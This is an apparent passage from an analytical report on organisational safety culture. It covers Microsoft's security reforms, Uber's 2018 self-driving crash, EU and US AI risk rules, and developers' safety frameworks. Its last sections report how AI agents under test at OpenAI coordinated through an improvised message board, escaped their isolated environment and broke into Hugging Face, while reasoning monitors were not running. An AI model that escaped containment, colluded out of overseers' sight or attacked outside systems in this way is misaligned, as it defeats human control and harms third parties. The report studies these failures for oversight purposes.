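| Opinion | Score of 88 for staff who say they prioritise security (2026) | Staff know which answer the company wants |
| State of systems | Sign-in that resists phishing: 99.6% (November 2025), 99.97% (July 2026) | Software enforces it |
| State of systems | Unused apps removed: 730,000 (September 2024), 1.4 million (July 2026) | A clean-up project |
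| Outcome | No published rate of breaches or harm to customers | |

The training figures are the least informative about culture. Microsoft (2025) sensibly chooses topics where employees' judgement matters, such as recognising attempts to trick them, because it estimates that about 80% of security incidents start with phishing or a compromised identity. But the 2016 key stayed active because Microsoft decided to stop replacing keys and failed to fund the alternative, and a course about suspicious emails does not address either problem.

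Microsoft's main evidence about culture is the nine-point rise reported in its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025). The summary omits the question, the scale, the starting score and the response rate. Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that Russian state hackers had got into its executives' email, so the baseline survey in February probably reached engineers at a low point, and some recovery was likely whatever the company did.

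Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* calls this sentiment a leading indicator, because engineers who dislike a control are more likely to bypass it. It also says the improvement reflects how well security now fits into their daily work. If so, the nine-point improvement may mostly measure what engineers think of the tools. That is useful to know, but an engineer could be pleased with the tools and still expect to be ignored when reporting a flaw. Microsoft's latest results, announced in *Securing our future* (2026), include the training figure but no new figure for sentiment.

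Business Insider's *Internal Microsoft Surveys Show How Employees Feel About Managers* (2026), which draws on a leaked memo, gives a score of 88 for the statement "I prioritize addressing security challenges in my role", up one point from the previous survey. No other statement scored higher. The statement has the same weakness as the nuclear workers' near-unanimous agreement that raising concerns was their own responsibility. Employees are rating their own conduct, on a subject that now counts in their performance reviews. A better statement would be about what their manager did the last time security threatened a deadline.

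About 71% of employees took part. If the score is the share of favourable answers, the figure for the whole company could be anywhere from 62% to 91%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond. Staff also noticed that the main results left out questions about whether they were getting a good deal and whether they had confidence in the company's leaders, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft dropped the one survey question its employees actually cared about*. Confidence in leaders is close to what researchers mean by tone from the top, so its absence makes the initiative harder to judge.

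The engineering figures are the most convincing because some of them measure fixes to the causes of the 2023 breach. By September 2024 Microsoft had moved its main signing keys into hardware designed to prevent theft, and it now replaces them automatically in its public and US government clouds. The Cyber Safety Review Board had found that automatic replacement would have made the stolen key useless by 2023. These changes make the same failure much less likely, even if attitudes to risk at Microsoft have not changed.

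Microsoft's progress against its own plan has been slower. In November 2025, five of the 28 objectives were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three as having reached their target, three as nearing completion and 12 as having made significant progress. If the total is still 28, the other ten had not reached any of these stages after more than two and a half years. The targets may be demanding, and Microsoft warned early on that some would never reach 100% because its systems keep changing.

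Microsoft says it checks its figures carefully before publishing them, but it has no outside reviewer like Commonwealth Bank's. Practical 365's *Practical Protection* notes that Microsoft had committed to quarterly reports, which would have meant about eight by July 2026 instead of the four it published. It also says it is hard to tell from the outside whether the initiative is working. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have returned to check, but the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

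### Later breaches and investigations

Two events in July 2025 are better evidence of outcomes, though they support different conclusions. In the first, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft document-sharing program that many customers run on their own servers. Microsoft had issued a fix on 8 July, but it was incomplete, and attackers got round it before the company released emergency updates. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which Russian hackers had also breached through the weakness that the engineer reported in 2017. The fix may have been incomplete because Microsoft rushed it, or just because the bug was difficult.

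In the same month, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Microsoft's identity service that could have let an attacker take over almost any customer's accounts. An old part of the system failed to check which customer a token came from. The case counts against the initiative because the flaw closely resembled the 2023 failure, in which a key for consumer accounts opened business ones, and because an outsider had again found the problem. In the initiative's favour, Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

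Press investigations have also raised the issue of how much Microsoft tells the people who are supposed to check its work. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China were helping to maintain Defense Department cloud systems, supervised by American "digital escorts" who often lacked the skill to tell what the engineers were doing. It also pointed out that the government relies on outside assessors who are hired and paid by the company they assess. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had disclosed a similar arrangement for another government cloud in its official paperwork, but declined to hand over the documents. It has since stopped using engineers in China for government systems.

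Schneier (2026), in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*, describes a 2026 ProPublica investigation which found that federal officials had approved another Microsoft cloud for government customers with a kind of "buyer beware" notice. Poor documentation had left reviewers with a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", so they could not tell whether it was secure. The Cyber Safety Review Board had criticised Microsoft for a lack of openness, and this case suggests that the problem went beyond one uncorrected blog post.

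None of these cases gives a rate of harm. Microsoft is under constant attack and would suffer some breaches even with an excellent culture. The number that become public also depends on how hard attackers try and how carefully victims look for breaches. Geller (2026) reports in *Accountability, oversight and AI* that the company's leaders said in September 2026 that they were seeing results. They may be right, but nobody outside Microsoft can yet check their claim against a count of harms.

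### Uber's self-driving unit

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at a phone.

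The NTSB published its findings in November 2019. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and also blamed the unit for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention when an automated system usually works. It attributed all three failures to the unit's "inadequate safety culture", a blunter judgement than its later one on Boeing.

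Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the car was driving itself. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with that braking on, and the car avoided the collision in 17.

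Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, had also emailed executives and lawyers to warn that the cars were often in accidents and that some operators lacked proper training. According to *The Information*, which published the email in December 2018, Miller wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February and that the unit should not be hitting things every 15,000 miles. As with the survey at Texas City, the warning came too soon before the accident to show how the company would eventually have responded. The email does show that the unit had the information to calculate an accident rate.

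Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It ran the early tests in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The unit also hired safety specialists, let staff report safety concerns anonymously and set up a board of outside advisers. It began to build a safety management system, a formal process like those airlines use to find hazards, make someone responsible for each one and check that the fix works. The NTSB welcomed these changes but found the system unfinished and recommended that Uber complete it.

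The pandemic halted testing in March 2020, and in December Uber agreed to transfer the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. The reformed unit's public road record therefore covers about 15 months of cautious driving.

The absence of another death in that time is almost no evidence of improvement. Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million miles in self-driving mode before the crash. If they drove another 300,000 miles afterwards (a hypothetical figure) at the same risk per mile, the chance of no death would be about 90%.

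Minor collisions would have been much more informative. At Miller's rate of one per 15,000 miles, the unit would have expected 20 in that distance, and the chance of recording ten or fewer would have been only about 1%. Uber could have published this comparison, but it would not have shown the cause of any drop, because slower cars with two attentive people inside should hit fewer things whatever the culture.

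### What would separate culture from tools, money and pressure

Both companies had strong reasons to improve that were unrelated to shared habits. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), by April 2025 Microsoft's security initiative had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. At an assumed cost of $200,000 a year for each engineer, that is more than $6 billion. Microsoft also said it had hired 1,600 more security engineers in a year and planned to add 800 more posts, according to Ars Technica's *Microsoft in damage control mode says it will prioritize security over AI* (2024). That much extra work should have fixed many problems even if the company's culture had not changed.

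To give the culture measures any credit, an outsider would need evidence that the other explanations do not predict.

| Other explanation | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| New tools | Among teams with the same tools, those with better culture scores repeat fewer old mistakes |
| More money | The gains last after the extra staff return to other work |
| Outside pressure | Staff find and disclose serious flaws when no journalist or official is asking |
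| Easier conditions | Accident rates fall on the same roads and at the same speeds |

Introducing measures at different times can also help separate their effects. Suppose every division gets a new scanning tool in January, but only half get a deputy security chief then and the rest get one in July. By June the average time to fix a serious flaw has dropped from 60 days to 40 in the first group and from 60 to 50 in the second. The tool probably explains the ten days that both groups gained, and the deputies may explain the first group's other ten. Microsoft introduced most of its measures across the whole company within about a year, which leaves few comparisons of this kind. The deputy functions it added in 2025 came later, but they mainly cover areas such as suppliers, finance and European regulation, which are hard to compare with product groups.

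Microsoft could still publish more from records it should already have. The most useful figures would be how long serious warnings from its own engineers stay open, which was the central issue in the 2017 case, and how often its staff find a serious flaw or intrusion before an outsider does. It could also publish the number of launches it has delayed for security, the exceptions it has granted, and the full wording and results of its sentiment survey by division. Some of this would help attackers if it were recent and detailed, but annual totals, published a year late and checked by someone outside Microsoft, would reveal very little.

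## What AI rules and company documents say about risk culture

Microsoft chose what to publish about its culture. AI developers now have less freedom, because since 2025 the European Union and three American states have adopted rules on how developers manage severe risks. The rules are fairly precise about who is responsible for a risk and how staff can report one, but vague about culture. Most developers have written little about their culture, and what they have written is poor evidence of how they behave.

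### Four responsibilities in the EU Code

Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help companies comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary. The safety chapter concerns only the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the risk of harm large enough to affect a whole society.

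Under Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice* (2025), these developers assign four responsibilities:

- Oversight: a board committee or an independent council supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- Ownership: the executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research or the head of product, manage its risks and the response to serious incidents. They pass narrower duties to the managers below them.
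- Support and monitoring: at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks on them. This person must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance: a chief auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the company's methods are adequate, with help from internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones.

This is the three lines model with the board above it. A developer that adopts all four arrangements, scaled to its risks, is presumed to have met this part of the commitment. Smaller companies can use simpler versions, such as a single director in place of a committee.

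The head of product is still responsible for both the launch and its risks, so owning the risk still involves a conflict of interest. The Code relies on the second executive to counter it. But even with the two jobs separated, a chief risk officer whose wealth is mostly in company shares also gains from a successful launch.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's leadership to make sure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters more here than it would at a bank because safety testers often need the same scarce chips as the researchers who build the models. A company could therefore leave its safety testers short of computing power without cutting anyone's budget. The Code sets no minimum for any of the four resources and requires only that they be appropriate to the risk.

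### Seven signs of a healthy culture

Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and lists seven examples of what that looks like. The table pairs each example with evidence a company could produce and a way appearances could mislead. The second and third columns are not part of the Code.

| Example in the Code | Evidence a company could produce | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
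| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework to staff | Launches that leaders delayed for safety | An email from the chief executive costs nothing |
| People can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Minutes that record objections and what became of them | Objections come after the real decision |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules for those who assess risk | A small safety bonus sits beside a large share award |
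| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Exact questions, results and response rates by team | The average hides one frightened team |
| Staff use internal channels and the company acts on reports | Age of the oldest open report | Managers close reports without fixing anything |
| Staff hear about the whistleblower policy every year and can easily find it | The policy and the date it went out | Few people read it |
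| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | Later pay, promotions and departures of those people | Retaliation looks like an ordinary bad review |

Because these are only examples, a developer can sign the Code and never survey its staff. If it does run a survey, Measure 8.3 doesn't require it to send the results to the board. The results could still reach the board through the assurance duty, because an auditor who has to tell directors whether the company manages risk adequately could include them in that report.

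The survey example is also easy to satisfy on paper because it sets no pass mark or minimum response rate. A developer could report that its staff are comfortable even if most of those who feel unsafe did not answer.

The three things the survey should cover also need different kinds of question. Comfort is an opinion, so a company has to ask staff how they feel. Knowledge of the channels and the framework can be tested, and people often think they know more than they do. A company could ask what has to happen when a model fails a particular safety test and count the right answers, rather than ask staff whether they understand the framework.

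### Who has signed, and what Brussels can enforce

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act if they offer their models in Europe, but they have to show their compliance in some other way.

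The Commission enforces the Act itself, and the relevant article requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not mention culture. A developer with a poor risk culture would therefore not clearly be breaking the law, though it would find it harder to rely on the Code as proof of compliance. The rules took effect in August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information, get access to models or order a recall from 2 August 2026.

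Bank supervisors needed years to learn how to assess culture, and the Commission's first cases are more likely to be about missing documents or unreported incidents than about culture. The Commission could still learn a good deal by asking a signatory for the wording of its last staff survey, the response rate in each safety team and a list of what changed as a result. Outsiders will see less, because signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but commit to publishing only summaries, and only where necessary.

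### What the American state laws add

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is stricter than the Code about how companies handle employees' reports, though it doesn't cover surveys or tone from the top. It added a section to the state's Labor Code that protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. They must also share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

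These two duties address the parts of the reporting process that companies most often neglect. Staff find out what happened to their reports, and directors get a regular indicator that management cannot leave out. But the indicator covers only what people chose to report through that channel. If staff don't trust the channel, directors will see an empty list every quarter and may take it as good news. The new protections also do not cover an ordinary engineer who happens to notice a danger.

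New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is mostly about reporting to the state. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Employees who speak up there rely mainly on the state's general whistleblower law, which already forbids retaliation against workers who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois goes further on outside checks and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

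California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, though according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. For example, a company has reason to write "we may run drills as appropriate," which it could hardly break, instead of "we will run a safety drill every quarter."

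### What developers have put in writing

That study, by the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 10% that it barely does, and 75% that it covers the subject well with minor gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, including those on culture, and two others reviewed the scores. The researchers deliberately made the benchmark demanding by basing it on industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

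Several criteria closely match the responsibilities in the EU Code. The counts below come from the study's full table of scores. The numbers in the study's text sometimes differ slightly, such as nine low scorers for risk culture where the table has eight.

| Part of the EU Code | Closest criterion in the study | Companies with 10% or less | A strong example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee for risk | 9 of 12 | OpenAI's board committee can get management's decisions reversed |
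| Ownership | A clear owner for each risk | 7 of 12 | Microsoft gives the job to designated senior executives |
| Support and monitoring | An executive risk officer | 8 of 12 | Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Assurance | Internal audit of AI risk | 8 of 12 | Microsoft's framework is subject to independent internal audit |
| Healthy risk culture | Training, drills and similar habits | 8 of 12 | NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills |

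Even the strong examples are unclear on some points. Anthropic's officer approves decisions to train or deploy models and also oversees how the company applies its framework. The researchers could not tell whether the officer makes the risky decisions or checks them, which affects whether the arrangement complies with the Code's ban on combining those roles.

NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, at 75%. Its framework describes drills, as well as interviews with engineering teams to pick up early signs of risk. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, for reasons that have little to do with whether people speak up. Anthropic scored for its compulsory information security training. xAI wrote that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI, which would produce forecasts, not measure safety climate.

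The study scored tone from the top and the freedom to speak up separately. It based the tone score on language that shows a strong commitment to managing risk, and xAI got 50% partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Like the values that companies advertise on their websites, this score reflects what leaders have written, not what staff think of those leaders.

The scores for speaking up are based on more specific promises. Anthropic got 90% for a channel for anonymous reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer, a policy against retaliation and a way to complain to the board about that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, in a way that could stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, also got 90%, although SaferAI helped write its framework.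 Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

The three culture criteria together make up 2.5% of the total score, so a company that went from zero to full marks on risk culture would gain only 2.5 points out of 100. A developer that wanted to climb the ranking would probably gain more by improving in other areas.

These scores also describe frameworks from 2025, and several companies have since revised theirs. The study used Anthropic's May 2025 version, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. So some of the lowest culture scores may be out of date.

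A fuller framework can still contain weaker promises. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models come close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One argument for these changes is that a company that stops alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. But few signals from leaders commit a company to giving up as much as a pledge to stop regardless of competitors, and staff who see leaders withdraw it may conclude that safety has become a lower priority.

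### Whistleblowing policies and what became of them

The Future of Life Institute considered more than the frameworks when it graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a 35-question survey of the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone agreed or that one expert gave a B and another a D. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its index counts whether companies endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, but not in the governance grades.

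For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−. The other four companies failed. The grades cover each company's legal structure, the openness and quality of its whistleblowing policy, and its record when people have spoken up.

All four companies that did not answer the survey got a D− or an F, though Z.ai answered and still failed. As with staff surveys, it is hard to tell why a company did not respond. It may have nothing good to report, or it may not care what the institute thinks. In both cases, the experts had less evidence in its favour.

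Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details through the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The better policies offer several ways to report and cover matters specific to AI, such as breaches of the safety framework or misleading statements to regulators. But staff who doubt that anyone will act on a report gain little from another way to submit one, and even the leading companies scored at or near zero on how to investigate reports and how to check that the system works.

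The experts also compared the policies with what had happened to people who spoke up, and found the two inconsistent at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. The mismatch was greatest at Meta. They thought its policy was reasonable, but the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases.

Some of this evidence could support more than one conclusion. At Google DeepMind, the experts counted both complaints of retaliation and employees' dissent over military contracts. Retaliation is clearly a bad sign, but open dissent may mean that staff feel free to disagree. The experts were divided over DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, where nobody had reported any retaliation. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the clean record. A clean record could mean that the company treats staff fairly, that staff never speak up or that reporters haven't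 asked.

### Staff surveys

None of this evidence comes from a representative survey of employees. The Future of Life Institute judges reporting culture from leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents. It acknowledges that by focusing on what it can document, it may undervalue safety culture. SaferAI's checklist for risk culture mentions training and drills but not surveys.

Microsoft, which has signed the Code, has at least published the change in its engineers' sentiment about security, but not the question it asked or the response rate. With little effort, a developer could improve on this by publishing four numbers a year: the share of all staff who feel safe raising a concern, the same share for its safety teams, and the response rate for each. It could withhold figures for teams so small that the results might identify individuals.

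### How much a written promise proves

Promises are weak evidence of a good risk culture mainly because companies with a bad one can make them too. Suppose half of all developers have a healthy risk culture, and 90% of those developers and 60% of the others publish a policy against retaliation. Finding such a policy then raises the probability that a developer's culture is healthy from 50% to 60%, while finding none lowers it to 20%. With these invented figures, a missing policy is much more informative than a published one. The figures would be different for a young company that has not yet written any policies.

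xAI is a useful test, because two groups of assessors looked at it in different ways. The table shows the five companies that both of them covered.

| Company | SaferAI's combined culture score | Future of Life Institute's governance grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63% | B |
| xAI | 58% | F |
| OpenAI | 15% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− |
| Meta | 3% | D+ |

Without xAI, the two columns would rank the companies in the same order. xAI's framework had the second-best culture score of all 12, but the institute's experts found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. The comparison is rough, since the assessments cover different topics and xAI did not answer the institute's survey. It still shows that a well-worded framework can describe much more than outsiders can confirm.

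A company may also do more than it publishes. Mistral signed the EU Code but had no published safety framework, according to the institute. It may have given the AI Office a framework that the public cannot read.

Documents are more useful as a standard for checking a company's conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Outsiders could call this a broken promise only because xAI had put the commitment in writing. A director or regulator can likewise check a promise of regular safety drills by asking for the date of the last one, but nobody can check whether a company "seriously considers" safety.

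When one company promises something, it becomes harder for others to argue that it is impractical. A framework that combined the best entry on each culture criterion would score 72%, while the typical company scores about 18%. But SaferAI's researchers point out that companies outside the leading group may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes it easier to promise more. NVIDIA, which has the highest risk culture score, is outside the leading group.

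Changes between versions may be the most informative thing about these documents. In 2025 Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal safety bodies with the words "appropriate governance function", so a reader can no longer tell who has to review a dangerous model. In the same year xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The researchers found no clear justification for either company's changes, but a developer can simplify its public text while improving its internal work, so the changes don't prove that either company became less careful. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it published its reasons at length, so staff and outsiders could at least dispute them.

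## What incidents and staff accounts show about AI developers

A developer's written policies are weak evidence of what happens when an employee raises an alarm. A security breach in July 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to see what happened at OpenAI. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) got out of the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later published a timeline showing that its staff had noticed signs of trouble weeks beforehand.

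### The path of the warnings

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from the technical report that OpenAI released with it on 26 August. The first row comes from a September report in The New York Times that two employees had written to executives months before the breach. Twenty House Democrats repeated this in a letter, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

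| When | What people at OpenAI knew | What happened next | Time left before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two employees thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests | Executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time | Months |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The significance was still not apparent to incident leaders in July | About six weeks |
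| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a test whose agents were passing messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | 14 days |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of an internal system | They took it offline and rebuilt it | 6 days |
| 7 July | The known weakness was closed | Tests resumed, and agents were back on the internet by the next day | 4 days |

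The two employees spoke up, and the responders in June investigated the alert and correctly identified its source, so silence doesn't explain this failure. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Failing to act reflects worse on the company's culture, because a company can miss a sign through bad luck or bad tools.

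The June alert is the most revealing entry because it shows that responders already knew agents were using an internal tool as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of the next incident did not know the board existed. The information had got no further than the responders, in the middle of the organisation. At Texas City, by contrast, the survey reached senior executives before the explosion.

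OpenAI's response on 5 July was the kind of narrow repair the Columbia inquiry warned about. Staff closed the route the agents had used but did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating and would look for another.

OpenAI's own account supports the substance of the two employees' warning. The company had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on the tests involved in the breach. The executives' reported reply is harder to check. Pressure to release products is a plausible reason for the gap in monitoring, though an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

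Hindsight also makes the advice of 27 June hard to judge. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff handled that spring, or how many came to nothing. If there were hundreds, the advice looks much more reasonable than it does in a table that ends with a break-in.

Even so, stopping may have been the better policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 100 such alerts precedes a serious break-in and that each pause in testing wastes $50,000 of staff and computer time. Pausing after every alert would then cost $5 million per break-in prevented, almost certainly less than the July breach cost OpenAI in delayed research alone. But an engineer who follows this policy will pause unnecessarily 99 times out of 100, and colleagues will complain each time. Few people will keep doing it unless their leaders have told everyone in advance that they expect engineers to stop.

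The company accepted slightly more blame in its August blog post than in its technical report from the same month. The blog post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says "could have".

### Pauses and new rules

The biggest sacrifice in OpenAI's response was slowing its own research and training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that a significant number of research jobs stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. The expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and this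 continuing use leaves fewer chips for researchers, who compete for them.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. Staff would notice such a decision but could interpret it in more than one way. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It had also found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level defined as critical in its safety framework, and it had committed in that framework to pausing at that point. So the pause partly fulfilled a written commitment. That is to the company's credit, since several developers have weakened such commitments, but it is less informative than a pause nobody had required.

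The pause was also short. By 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) was calling GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's newest model in a letter to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The new rules for responding to alerts may matter more in the long run. When the monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, the people on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop to those who want to continue, so the engineer in the example above no longer has to justify each false alarm.

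OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The restart on 7 July is a good reason to settle who owns these risks. If a named person had been required to approve it, they would at least have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing.

The evidence that the new monitoring works is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and according to Constantin it later put the lead at more than 30 hours. But the company had used findings from its investigation to make a monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so a replay of the same incident is an easy test. A 30-hour lead is also much shorter than the six weeks staff already had, and an alert helps only if the person who receives it acts.

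### The board and the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is responsible for oversight. Associated Press' *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024) reports that the company created it in May 2024 to advise the full board on critical safety decisions. It is now a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. Below it, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are adequate and advises management. OpenAI says its investigation and repairs have gone through these bodies.

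That covers what happened after the breach. To judge how well the committee works as a safeguard, outsiders would need to know when it first heard about the message board and whether anyone told it about the two employees' warning. California's quarterly reports to directors would not necessarily have helped, because a letter sent straight to executives does not go through the anonymous channel those reports cover.

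The Foundation has since appointed a new board member, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback. Unlike BP's directors before Texas City, Christiano has the technical background to notice gaps in what managers report, as long as he receives the reports.

A reorganisation at OpenAI has made the lines of responsibility harder to follow. The company's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said the company has leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of whom report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times and OpenAI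 seem to agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold these duties, so they disagree mainly about whether to call the change a disbandment.

The case for the change is reasonable. A separate team can end up filing warnings without anyone acting on them, and people who sit with the engineers may learn of a problem sooner. Bank regulators and auditors would see a risk, though, because the change moves specialists who should challenge the work closer to the people who do it. The summer's events don't settle the argument. One team saw the first sign, other people handled the June alert, and the leaders in July knew too little about either, which is a reason to want someone who sees all the warnings together. But the Preparedness team existed throughout those weeks, and still nobody connected the signs.

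OpenAI had already dissolved two safety teams in 2024, the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, and the AGI Readiness team. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment, quit that year and has accused the company of neglecting safety for "shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported, in an article on the departure of policy researcher Miles Brundage, that Altman had earlier rebuked a board member for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. These episodes make the 2026 complaints seem less isolated, but the criticism still comes from people who left, and Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor.

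### Three dismissals and two explanations

At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the breach. The three give their account in a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in social media posts reported in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR, which appears in the table, is a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had let it examine internal records of the breach.

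| Researcher | Reason the company gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni, who worked on keeping models possible to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details first |
| Wang, who co-led work on safety cases | She opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

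All three believe these reasons were pretexts and that the company punished them for putting safety first or for working closely with outsiders. They deny leaking a story about Astra to the press. Korbak says the company told him nothing in writing, and a guard walked him out of the building.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company says it reached this conclusion after a thorough investigation. It also disputed the researchers' version of events and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

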